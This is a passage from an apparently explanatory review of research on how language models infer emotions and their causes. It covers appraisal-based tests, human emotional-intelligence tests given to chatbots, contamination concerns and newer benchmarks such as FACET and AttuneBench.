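Pair questions about nearby utterances gave the best result on every dataset, slightly beating the best earlier system on ECF, clearly beating it on ConvECPE and tying with it on RECCON. To check that the advantage held across models, Feng and colleagues compared pair questions with whole-conversation questions in 18 settings, covering three models and three kinds of input (text alone, and two ways of adding sound and video), with and without the limit to nearby utterances. Pair questions scored higher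 in all 18, by 1.9 to 8.3 points, but all the comparisons used ECF.

The gap depends on how many causes an emotion has. For emotions with two causes, like Ana's joy, whole-conversation questions found both causes 26% of the time, while pair questions found both 59% of the time. With three or more causes, the figures fell to 8% and 23%.

In another test, Feng and colleagues told the model which utterance was emotional and what the emotion was, then asked about its possible causes one by one. The model accepted between 92.7% and 98.1% of the true pairs of emotion and cause. They conclude that it can recognise causes but has difficulty returning a complete set.

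But the acceptance rate measures only recall, which a tendency to answer yes would also raise. In the main experiment, when the pair questions covered the full conversation, precision was 51% on ECF, 33% on ConvECPE and 52% on RECCON, so about half to two thirds of the model's yes answers were wrong. On ConvECPE, it accepted 43% of the false pairs in which the supposed cause was close by. These figures come from a differently trained version of the model, but they suggest that a tendency to answer yes accounts for some of the high acceptance rate.

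Feng and colleagues looked at how probable the model considered a yes for each pair of an emotion and a possible cause. When they compared a true cause with a false candidate for the same emotion, the true cause had the higher probability at least 86% of the time. The problem was the cut-off, which they fixed at 50% for every question. On ConvECPE with the full conversation, the model ranked every true cause above every false one for half of the emotional utterances, but the cut-off separated them cleanly for only a tenth. The models are therefore much more reliable at ranking candidates than at deciding which ones are likely enough to count as causes. Feng and colleagues added a second model to reconsider the most probable rejected candidate, which raised F1 by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

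These models are small, and each result comes from a single training run. Larger chatbots may handle long lists better, but the experiment did not include them.

### A trigger is not an explanation

Suppose Ben had said, before the vet rang, that the lump was in the same place as the one that killed their last dog. That remark doesn't cause Ana's relief, but anyone who missed it would underestimate how relieved she is. *They Are Not the Same* (Pan, Xia and Chan, 2026) calls this kind of utterance emotional context. In the paper's example, a customer is frustrated because a package has been returned. An earlier mention of previous contact with the company didn't trigger the frustration, but it shows that the problem has been going on for some time.

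Yes-or-no labels have no category for such remarks. Pan and colleagues relabelled the 86,075 candidate pairs in ConvECPE as cause, context or neither. A language model proposed the labels, and people then reviewed the difficult ones. On a sample of 330 hard judgements, human annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Most of the original labels stayed the same, but 9% of the pairs originally labelled as causes were relabelled as context, as were 5% of those originally rejected.

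Pan and colleagues then trained several systems on the new labels. The two that found the most context pairs identified 34% and 35.5% of them, and classed about 55% as unrelated to the emotion. All the systems were specialised classifiers that work from features of text, speech or video, so the results don't show how much context a chatbot would pick up.

These results are a reason to be careful with scores like Feng and colleagues'. Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels gave higher scores to unrelated utterances that were near the emotional one and shared words with it than to genuine causes further away. Pan and colleagues could also predict many of the classifiers' decisions from surface features alone, such as the distance between two utterances, who spoke them and how many words they shared. A system with a high F1 on this task can often find the trigger, but this may be partly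 because triggers tend to be close by.

### From a situation to an emotion

Every task so far assumes that the cause is somewhere in the text. People often work out a feeling from the situation instead, and appraisal theory describes how they might do it.

Appraisal theories share the idea that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event. The person assesses, usually unconsciously, whether the event matters, whether it helps or hinders what they want, who is responsible and whether they can do anything about it. Someone made redundant may feel angry if they think they can fight the decision, sad if they feel powerless, or relieved if they wanted to leave anyway.

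*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) points out that psychologists still disagree about whether these judgements produce emotions or are only the common-sense theory that observers use to explain other people's emotions. The difference matters for language models because a model trained on what people write could learn the observers' theory very well, whether or not that theory describes how emotions arise.

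Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues built a test from the theory in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024). In one of their stories, Amy wants to go to the local state college, while her parents prefer a private one. She is disappointed if only the private college accepts her. A friend who sees her disappointment can infer that the state college rejected her if they know she wanted to go there, or that she wanted to go there if they know the results.

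Each story in the test has an outcome, two appraisals and an emotion. Gandhi and colleagues hid one of these four parts and asked what it was. In half of the stories, they varied whether the outcome matched the person's goal and how much control the person felt. In the other half, they varied how safe and how expected the outcome was. Using every combination and adding pictures of facial expressions to half the questions, they produced 1,280 questions from 20 stories. They collected answers from 567 people, with about 20 people answering each question.

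In the stories about safety and expectedness, people chose the emotion that the theory predicted only 41% of the time, but they agreed with the majority of other participants 69% of the time. Gandhi and colleagues therefore marked the models against the majority answer rather than the theory's prediction.

The models tested were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all now old. In the stories about goals and control, Claude chose the same emotion as the majority 62% of the time, compared with 64% for a typical person and 25% for guessing. Claude matched the majority more often than a typical person did on how much control the character felt (87% against 73%), but less often on whether the character felt safe (61% against 70%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by about seven percentage points.

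This test is easier for models than real life would be, because the stories state what the characters want and believe. For example, a model has little to infer about Amy's goals when it reads "Amy wants to go to a local state college". Treating the majority answer as correct also favours any system that gives the typical answer.

### Real events

Tak and Gratch took their data from a collection of 1,200 short descriptions of real emotional events. The writers had rated their own appraisals of the events on 21 scales, and five readers had guessed those ratings. GPT-4's ratings agreed more closely with the average reader's than with the writer's on 20 of the 21 scales. On the scale for how responsible the writer was for the event, for example, its agreement was .78 with the average reader and .66 with the writer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

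GPT-4 had learned to interpret events as an onlooker would, much like the readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study. It predicted most of the writers' own ratings about as well as the average reader did. Tak and Gratch think an onlooker's view suits a system that writes stories but not one that offers therapy, which has to follow what a particular person feels.

The most detailed test of newer models is *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026). For this test, 1,000 people in the UK and the US described a recent emotional event, explained how they had judged it, rated it on 22 scales and chose as many emotions as applied. For 500 of the accounts, five observers each read the story and tried to answer as the writer had. Six language models did the same.

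GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came slightly closer to the writers' ratings than the observers did. They were also better at picking the writers' negative emotions, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.64 against the observers' 0.56. They were worse at positive ones, scoring 0.56 and 0.49 against 0.62, because they often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. In a sample of 100 accounts, judges found that the two models' explanations matched the writers' own 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the observers' explanations. The models wrote longer explanations, though, which gave them more chances to overlap with the writers'. GPT-4o had also helped the writers put their accounts together, which may have made them easier for a language model to read.

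All six models were better at judging whether an event mattered to the writer than who was accountable, how much control the writer had or how certain the writer felt. Sun and colleagues note that children learn about emotions in a similar order, with relevance early and control and accountability later. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and three open models all linked emotions to whether an event helped or hindered someone's goals, but none could reliably identify which emotions went with blaming oneself or another person.

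Blame often separates one negative emotion from another. If a friend misses your wedding, you might feel angry if she forgot, worried if you can't reach her, or guilty if you never posted the invitation. All three situations are unpleasant and matter to you, so a model that judges only relevance and pleasantness can't tell which emotion you would feel.

### Do models use appraisals?

A model could pick the right emotion from learned associations between words and emotions, without working out how the person judged the event. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave each model a story with the writer's explanation of it, then replaced that explanation with one from an observer who had judged the event differently. If the model relied on the explanation, its answers should move in the same direction as the human ratings.

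GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Qwen model usually changed their answers. A Llama model and PsyLLM, which was fine-tuned on counselling dialogues, changed theirs much less, even though both were reasonably good at naming negative emotions. EmoLLaMA, which was trained specifically on emotion data, hardly changed its answers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes simple predictors that identify appraisals, such as pleasantness and whether another person was responsible, from a model's internal activity. Altering the activity that corresponds to an appraisal changes the emotion that the model infers. Together with the results from Sun and colleagues, this suggests that some models use something like appraisals, and that accurate emotion labels are not enough to show which models do.

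Sun and colleagues found that each model predicted a writer's ratings better when given the writer's explanation, but most predictions got worse when the model was given an explanation it had written itself. GPT-5.2's F1 on negative emotions fell by 0.10, which put it below the human observers. The models tended to write in exaggerated emotional language, which may have made their predictions too extreme.

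That seems to contradict Gandhi and colleagues, who found that reasoning step by step helped. The difference may be that their stories state what the character wants and how much control she feels, so the model only has to combine these facts. Real accounts leave much of this out, so a model that reasons step by step has to guess and then builds on its guesses.

### One kind of guilt

Guilt over a forgotten birthday may feel quite different from guilt over snapping at a child. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), since updated with newer models, examines how much people and models allow for such differences. It uses 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions. Each prompt asks the reader to imagine being in one situation and feeling a named emotion, then to rate the experience on 17 appraisal scales. Seventy-two people in the US and eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini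 3.7 Flash, answered the same questions.

The models gave similar ratings to situations that shared an emotion and very different ratings to those that didn't. People's ratings overlapped far more. A simple classifier that saw only the ratings identified the emotion with an F1 of 0.63 to 0.80 for the models, but only 0.26 for people. The newest models' ratings separated the emotions most clearly, and different companies' models agreed with one another more than different groups of people did. Tak and Gratch had seen signs of this in GPT-4. In a set of 200 invented stories, ten of its appraisal ratings identified the intended emotion 95% of the time, compared with 46% for people's ratings.

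Some of the variation in human ratings is noise, since fewer than four people on average rated each situation. But people who rated one half of their situations in an unusual way tended to rate the other half in the same way, so much of the variation reflects real differences between people. In related work, Sun and colleagues found that their models were little better than chance at predicting which judgements about an event would divide observers.

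The models in *Too Categorical to be Human* did worse when the prompt did not name the emotion, interpreting the situation as a different emotion from the intended one 47% of the time. It's hard to say how bad that is, because people did not take the same test. In Tak and Gratch's stories, people choosing from 20 emotions missed the intended one about 35% of the time. Even when the models identified the intended emotion, their ratings were much more uniform than people's.

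### When nobody states the cause

The message about the new job, whose writer keeps picking up the phone to tell Mum, shows a limit of these abilities. A system that extracts pairs of emotions and causes could give little more than "and then I remember" as the cause of the grief. Those words mark when the feeling arrives, but they don't say what the writer remembers.

A reader can infer more from appraisals. If Mum has died, the loss is certain, there may be nobody to blame and the writer can't undo it, which fits grief. If she and the writer have fallen out, someone is probably to blame and the writer could still phone her, which fits anger, guilt or longing. In both cases the event matters and is unwelcome, and models judge those two things fairly well. They are weakest at judging accountability, control and certainty, which distinguish the two cases.

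Most people would probably guess that Mum has died, and a current model probably would too, since models are good at giving the typical reader's answer. But there is evidence that models treat each emotion much the same across situations, which suggests they would be worse at allowing for the possibility that the writer's mother is alive and not speaking to the writer.

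## Do they pass emotional intelligence tests written for people?

Psychologists' tests of emotional intelligence have answer keys and records of how people scored, so they seem like an obvious way to compare models with people. Researchers began giving these tests to chatbots in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out.

One of the first such tests given to language models was the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS). People read 20 short scenes and write how they and another character would feel in each. Markers score the answers using a manual that gives each emotional state a value. Vzorin and colleagues report that an early ChatGPT scored 2.84 standard deviations above the human average, and 4.26 above it a month later. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024), Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues gave the LEAS to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. Both scored 97 out of 100,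 while French men averaged 56 and French women 59.

Elyoseph and colleagues asked how "a human" would feel instead of "you", because a chatbot has no feelings of its own to report. This removed the part of the test that asks people about their own feelings. The models' long answers probably raised their scores too. When asked about someone who learns by phone that their mother has died, Bard listed shock, grief, sadness, anger, guilt and confusion, with a line or two on each.

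GPT-4 had more uneven results on the MSCEIT, which sets the human average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Vzorin and colleagues gave it a Russian version three times. It scored 117 to 128 on understanding emotions, 103 to 110 on managing them and 85 to 88 on using them. On the questions about using emotions, 40% of its answers changed between runs. They also asked GPT-4 to explain 25 of its answers on understanding emotions. Of the 19 correct answers, 5 had explanations that two experts considered meaningless.

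### Five tests and their answer keys

Schlegel and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in December 2024 and January 2025, with six models and five tests. Two tests concern understanding emotions, and three concern managing them.

The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) has 42 questions. In one, "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work", and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The answer is relief, because the test's key comes from an appraisal theory that links relief to the end of an unpleasant situation. Austin (2010), in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence*, contrasts this key with that of the MSCEIT, which is based on pooled answers. If one accepts the theory, a STEU answer can be right even if most people choose a different one.

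In the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), people choose the most effective of four actions in each of 44 situations. MacCann (2006), in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, drew the situations from interviews with 50 people and the possible actions from the responses of 99 others. Panels of emotion researchers, psychologists, therapists and life coaches then judged the actions. In a typical example from *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, the University of Geneva's press release about the study, a colleague steals Michael's idea and gets the credit. Michael can argue with him, talk to their superior, resent him silently or steal an idea back. The best answer is to talk to the superior. Some people might prefer to talk calmly with the colleague first, but the test doesn't include that option.

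In the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends), people read 20 longer stories and choose the pair of emotions that best fits each one. The correct answers are based on earlier research into the thoughts, bodily sensations, expressions and urges to act that typically accompany each emotion.

The last two tests are parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), which is set in the workplace. In the regulation part, the test-taker imagines being upset and chooses two of four thoughts. Two are helpful, such as accepting what happened, and two are harmful, such as brooding on it. Each helpful choice earns half a point. In the management part, somebody else is upset, and the five options are different ways of handling conflict, from giving in to competing. The correct answer for each situation is based on a theory of conflict management. Each option is correct in 4 of the 20 situations,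 so somebody who always compromised would score 0.20.

### The scores

Each model took each test ten times, in a new conversation each time. Across all five tests the models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that first validated the tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek V3 did best, at 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst, at 76%. The other three were ChatGPT-4, Copilot 365 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and all six models are now old.

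For comparison, the table also includes the score expected from random guessing and results from people whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited for the second half of their study. These people took shorter forms of the STEM and STEU.

| Test | Six models | People, original study (number) | People, later sample | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 0.78 | 0.52 (112) | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| STEU | 0.78 | 0.60 (200) | 0.63 | 0.20 |
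| GEMOK-Blends | 0.85 | 0.67 (180) | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| GECo regulation | 0.86 | 0.56 (149) | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| GECo management | 0.75 | 0.45 (149) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

People scored barely above chance on GECo regulation, where choosing two thoughts at random earns half a point on average. The models' 0.86 is therefore one of their most impressive results, although it may also mean that the test rewards choosing thoughts that sound healthy, while people choose what they would really think.

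Questions that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. Across 105 questions, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at .46 with the share of correct answers from the models. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may be using the same cues in the text. The models also agreed closely with one another.

A model can beat the average person without having more insight than people have collectively. Suppose that on every question, half of test-takers choose the right answer and the rest are spread over the other options. The average person scores 50%, while a program that always gives the most popular answer scores 100%. Language models are good at giving the typical answer, so some of their lead may come from this effect. A fairer test would compare them with a majority vote of people.

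### When ChatGPT wrote the tests

Schlegel and colleagues then asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests. They told it the correct answers to the questions it had missed, then prompted it for new questions in the same format, with an answer key. To check that it had not just paraphrased the originals, they had 434 people rate the similarity of 3,174 pairs of old and new situations. Of the 105 new situations, 92 had no close match. One of the other 13 was about Karen, who is lonely after her favourite coworker moves to another branch. It resembled three original situations about losing touch with colleagues, though none of those mentioned loneliness.

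Five groups of 90 to 97 people, 467 in all, each took the original and new versions of one test, without knowing that a chatbot had written the new one. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new tests. Schlegel and colleagues then used an equivalence test to check whether the difference was smaller than a margin chosen in advance, 0.2 standard deviations, and found that it was.

The new and original tests were equally hard only on average. People scored 93% on ChatGPT's version of the STEM and 69% on the original, so the new version was far too easy. The new GEMOK-Blends was harder than the original, with scores of 47% and 68%. Only the new STEU was about as hard as the original.

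People who did well on an original test tended to do well on its replacement. The average correlation was .46, ranging from .27 for GEMOK-Blends to .74 for GECo regulation. A much higher average was unlikely because most of the original tests are noisy measures. Their internal consistency, or how far a test's questions agree with one another, ranged from .41 to .76 out of a maximum of 1.

Schlegel and colleagues could not establish equivalence for the other six properties they compared:

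- how clear people found the questions
- how realistic people found them
- how varied the situations were
- internal consistency
- the correlation with a vocabulary test
- the correlation with another emotional intelligence test

The differences were all small, below a quarter of a standard deviation, but some matter for what the tests measure. The new versions correlated at 0.24 with another emotional intelligence test, compared with 0.32 for the originals. The new STEU had an internal consistency of only 0.11, which means that answers to its questions were only weakly related.

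In the University of Geneva's press release, Schlegel said the new tests were as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals. The journal article is more cautious and concludes that ChatGPT-4 can write a first batch of questions but can't replace the trials that weed out bad ones. Still, writing new situations with answer keys that largely match people's answers takes more than remembering old questions.

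### How far ahead are the models?

The size of the models' lead depends on which people they are compared with. It falls from 25 percentage points to 19 against the later sample. For the STEU, *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) used scores from 118 psychology students at the University of Sydney, who averaged 0.71, higher than the 0.60 in the table. GPT-4o scored 0.80, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.73 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.71. Smaller models did much worse, with some near the level of guessing.

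The STEM figure of 0.52 may not be comparable with the models' 0.78. According to Austin, the experts' judgements gave each option a weight, whereas Schlegel and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong. If the original students' average came from those weights, the two figures are on different scales, and the later sample's 0.69 is a better comparison.

Schlegel and colleagues also counted 60 runs of six models as 60 test-takers, but ten runs of one model are closer to one person taking a test ten times. Because the runs varied so little, including them reduced the standard deviation and made the gap between models and people look larger. The reported gap falls from 3.1 to 2.7 standard deviations on GECo regulation, and from 1.1 to 1.0 on GEMOK-Blends, when measured against the spread among people alone.

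The effect on statistical significance is larger. For GEMOK-Blends, the reported t statistic, which compares a gap with its uncertainty, is 7.6. Counting each model once would reduce it to about 2.4, not far above the usual significance threshold of about 2. The models would still score higher on every test, but with much less certainty than in the published analysis.

Vocabulary may explain part of the models' lead. In MacCann's studies, STEU and STEM scores were strongly related to vocabulary, and the ability behind such tests correlated at .73 with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge people build up through learning. Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, found that two early chatbots had larger vocabularies than about 95% of 9,093 people. A vocabulary that large should help on tests that require distinguishing between emotions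 such as regret and guilt.

Vocabulary can't explain all of the models' advantage, though. In Schlegel and colleagues' later sample, people's scores on the original STEM didn't correlate with vocabulary (−.01), yet the models outscored people on it.

Klein and Kovacs raise a more basic objection to comparing models with human norms. When they repeated a question in another session, the chatbots changed their answer 42% of the time, far more often than one would expect of a person. The chatbots also sometimes chose words that were not among the options, even for questions they had answered correctly before. Their mistakes differed from those people usually make, so the questions may measure something different in a machine. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers must rule this out before they can interpret a model's score as they would a person's.

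### Had the models seen the answers?

Contamination is a clear risk here, because a model's pretraining data may have included a test or its answer key. Austin notes that the STEM, the STEU and their keys are freely available, while the MSCEIT is a commercial test whose publisher keeps the key. The questions in GEMOK-Blends are also online.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models had memorised four well-known questionnaires about personality and values. The researchers hid the key word in each statement, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the models to supply it. The models got 39% of these words right on average, and GPT-5 got 79%. GPT-5 was also the best at reproducing whole statements when given only the questionnaire's name and the statement's number. On this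 second test, the average model was no closer to the original wording than a plain definition of the trait would have been.

None of those questionnaires tests emotional intelligence, so the results show that contamination is a risk, not that it raised the models' scores in Schlegel and colleagues' study. The models did best on GECo regulation, whose questions are under copyright, and worse on the STEM and STEU, which anyone can download. This is weak evidence against contamination, because guessing gives a higher score on GECo regulation and copyrighted text can still end up in training data. Vzorin and colleagues chose the Russian MSCEIT partly to make memorised answers less likely, and GPT-4 still scored well on understanding emotions.

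The new questions ChatGPT wrote don't settle the matter, because only people answered them. ChatGPT had also just worked through the original tests when it wrote the new ones. A proper check would give models unseen questions that people had also answered. Nobody appears to have done this for the five tests, or to have repeated the comparison with 2026 models. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tests newer systems such as GPT-5, but with material written for models.

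### A detail that should not matter

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes giving models alternative forms of a test and checking whether their scores match their behaviour in realistic tasks. For emotional intelligence, *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. Fang, Xu and colleagues removed nine STEU questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background and gave the other 33 to 15 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the most right, 30 (91%), and the weakest model got 18 (55%).

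Fang and colleagues then gave the models a user profile like one a chatbot with memory might store. The questions were not about the user, so the profile should have made no difference. In the paper's example, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion and the correct answer is joy. The model chooses joy without a profile, but pride when the profile describes a privileged user and relief when it describes a disadvantaged one.

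Scores changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 91% to 80% with privileged users and 77% with disadvantaged ones. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 85% to 65% and 62%. These drops make it unlikely that a model has a stable level of emotional understanding that a single test can measure. The original scores didn't necessarily come from memory, though, because irrelevant information can also mislead a system that reasons well.

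### Choosing the best action and taking it

Schlegel and colleagues suggest that models may have an advantage over people in everyday life, because a tired or irritable person often does worse than they could, while a model can perform at its best every time. Fang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. The models did worse when they had information about the user, which chatbots often have.

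GECo management also asks people what they would do, not what would be best. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management* describes this as a measure of typical behaviour. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening at the risk of being late and telling him the meeting is too important to miss. A person who chooses to listen is predicting their own behaviour and could be wrong. A model has no meeting to attend, so its answer can only show which response it selects as suitable.

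Fang and colleagues reworded the STEM to test advice, which is closer to what chatbots do. A question about what Alex should do about his nerves before a presentation became, in effect, "I'm nervous about my presentation. What should I do?" Three models answered these questions for users who differed in age, gender, religion and ethnicity. The quality of the advice varied most with age and gender. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose worse advice for women and non-binary users than for men, while a small Qwen model did better with women and non-binary users. The models still only picked from four listed reactions, whereas a real user would get whatever advice the model wrote.

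## Is it one ability or several, and does it show in conversation?

Psychologists write emotional intelligence tests to measure differences between people, so they try the questions out on people first. AI researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to compare models. A benchmark can be harder than any test people would sit through, and can require models to write replies instead of choosing from a list. That lets researchers check whether a model that names emotions well also replies well. However, few benchmarks include scores from people, so it is hard to say what a good result would be.

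### From quizzes to role-plays

In *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote 400 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, half on understanding emotions and half on choosing what to do or say. They wanted questions that a model couldn't answer from common associations, such as the one between a bad mark and disappointment. In one question, a teacher uses F, for "full", as the highest mark, and a student gets an F on a hard test. The correct answer is pride, but the models tended to choose disappointment. In another, Susan is crying because she finally has a job offer, and her mother walks in and hugs her. The mother doesn't know about the offer yet, but the models tended to choose delight as her emotion.

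GPT-4 did best, and in English it scored 60% on understanding emotions and 76% on choosing a response. The understanding questions were harder partly because a model had to identify both the emotion and its cause, and guessing would get both right only 3% of the time. GPT-4 scored 72% on questions about complex emotions but 50% on those that depended on taking someone else's perspective. Human volunteers did better than GPT-4 on average, though only 12 people took each version of the test.

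In each of the 60 questions in the first EQ-Bench (Paech, 2023), a model reads a dialogue and predicts how intensely a character feels certain emotions. Models' scores correlated at .97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. That looks like evidence for a single ability that is not specifically emotional.

But the strength of a correlation depends on the range of things compared. Height is closely related to age among schoolchildren but hardly at all among adults. If a benchmark covers everything from tiny models to the strongest ones, almost any demanding written test will rank them in much the same order. Among the strongest models, which are close in general ability, differences in emotional skill could still have other causes.

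The third version of EQ-Bench replaced the quiz with 45 role-plays, most of them three turns long. According to EQ-Bench's site, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares two models' replies on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the reply offers support or a challenge as the scene requires, and the results are converted to Elo ratings. LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page, which collects published scores, lists only two models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking at 1586 and Grok 4.1 at 1585. The one-point gap is practically a tie, so reasoning before replying seems not to have helped Grok on this test.

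### Reading emotions and replying to them

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (May 2026) introduced FACET (Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test), which tests both skills in the same nine models, all from 2025. Of its 480 items, each in English and Chinese, 300 have a right answer. Some of these require the model to choose from 62 labels for an emotion that a speaker expresses openly, that a speaker hides, or that a situation would provoke. Others present a social dilemma or a person who may be suicidal.

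For the remaining items, the model writes a reply to someone who is upset. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the replies in pairs on five criteria, such as how natural they sound and how well they help the person cope. The table gives the English results, with percentages in the first three columns and an Elo rating in the last.

| Model | All questions with a right answer | Hidden emotions | Suicide risk | Dialogue rating |
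|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4 | 38.3 | 72.2 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8 | 31.9 | 64.4 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 1079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7 | 30.8 | 56.7 | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9 | 23.3 | 51.7 | 1263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 48.9 | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7 | 24.7 | 45.6 | 1150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8 | 24.2 | 41.7 | 891 |

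In English, GPT-5 came second on the questions and eighth in dialogue, while Kimi K2 came sixth on the questions and first in dialogue. In Chinese, GPT-5 again came second on the questions but last in dialogue. Across all nine models, the two rankings correlate at about −.3 in both languages. With so few models, that is indistinguishable from zero, but it doesn't support the idea that one ability accounts for performance on both.

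Some contests were more one-sided than the ratings suggest. On the usual Elo scale, a model 314 points behind should win about 14% of the time, but GPT-5 won 1.4% of its decided contests against Kimi K2 in English. The researchers calculated the ratings with TrueSkill, a method related to Elo, and gave extra credit for decisive wins.

In one test message, a woman says she took the day off to prepare a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband came home at ten without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. Doubao's reply addressed that contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered structured options for talking to him.

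Dialogue skill also seems to involve more than one ability. In English, GPT-5 had the lowest rating for naturalness (604) but one of the two highest for helping users manage their emotions (1474). It apparently gave useful advice in a way the judge found unnatural. Gemini had the lowest rating for helping users manage their emotions (567) and a middling one for naturalness (1087).

The manner of a reply matters because the researchers told the judge to favour short replies and to penalise long ones, lists and stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel". They say that users find such phrases inauthentic, but no users rated the replies. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), human raters gave formulaic replies from models higher marks for empathy than replies that people had written. A judge with different instructions might have ranked GPT-5 higher.

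### Hidden emotions and suicide risk

Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones. In one item, Mary finds that her husband is deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. After he brushes her off, she says that he and his ex are chatting so happily that perhaps she should leave them to it. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger. In another, a senior employee calls a younger colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The correct answer is aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose grievance. The models often mistook polite resistance for hurt feelings in this way.

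No model got more than 38.3% of the hidden emotions right in English. GPT-5 scored 31.9% in English and 57.6% in Chinese on scenarios meant to be the same. The researchers translated the items back to check that the meaning had not changed, but they had also chosen the 62 labels partly for their relevance to Chinese emotional expression, so the labels may fit English less well. If so, the English scores understate how much the models understood.

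The models differed most on suicide risk, where they had to place a person on a five-level scale from passive thoughts of suicide (level 1) to an attempt or preparations for one (level 5). Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level in 72% of English cases and 77% of Chinese cases, GPT-5 in 64% and 73%, and GLM-4.5 in 46% and 34%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Most errors involved the middle three levels. Models usually overestimated the risk when the signs conflicted, as when someone complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday.

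Even experts might disagree about some of these cases. John, who is 15, sobs at night, has a small knife and has written a note asking whether anyone would care if he disappeared. But he keeps up his schoolwork and has just invited classmates to play basketball. The answer key puts him at level 2, active thoughts of suicide without a concrete plan. The description doesn't state that he wants to die, so another clinician could argue for level 1, or could worry more about the knife. A wrong answer here may be one level off, a much smaller error than missing the danger altogether.

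### Two hundred real conversations

FACET's users are fictional, and most of its scenarios last a single turn. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real conversations. In each one, one of eleven adults in the US talked to one of eight unnamed chatbots about an assigned topic, such as money or friends, for at least five exchanges. Participants could mark changes in their mood as they talked, using 20 words from a standard mood questionnaire. Afterwards they went back over each turn and answered yes-or-no questions about what the reply had done and what they had wanted it to do.

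The chatbot used those answers to write a second reply, and the participant then wrote a third. The participant compared the three replies in pairs and chose the better one each time. Lubrano and colleagues then had 11 newer models go through the conversations turn by turn and predict all these judgements. Pareto, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, explains in *Introducing AttuneBench* that the design relies on participants' own judgements because only the person in the conversation knows what they felt and what kind of reply they wanted.

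Lubrano and colleagues measured how well the models predicted preferences in two ways. One is the share of pairs in which the model picked the same reply as the participant. The other is Kendall's τ, which compares whole rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If a participant ranks her own reply first, the chatbot's second reply next and the original last, a model that swaps the last two gets two pairs right and one wrong. Its accuracy is 67% and its τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 11 models, had an accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, and an average τ of 0.34.

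Five models had a negative τ, meaning their rankings tended to run against the participants'. It was about −0.13 for GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Grok 4, and so close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that they did about as well as guessing. Participants probably often preferred the reply they had written themselves, which may explain some of this. A model that favoured chatbot prose would then do badly, and one that could recognise human writing would do well, regardless of how well it understood the participant.

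Doing well on one task had little relation to doing well on another. Opus 4.7 was best at ranking replies but worst at predicting the yes-or-no answers about what participants had wanted (76.7%, against 82.7% for Mistral Large). Qwen 2.5 72B was worst at ranking replies but best at predicting how participants would rate the chatbot on the four branches of emotional intelligence. Only GPT-5.5 was near the top both turn by turn and on questions about the whole conversation.

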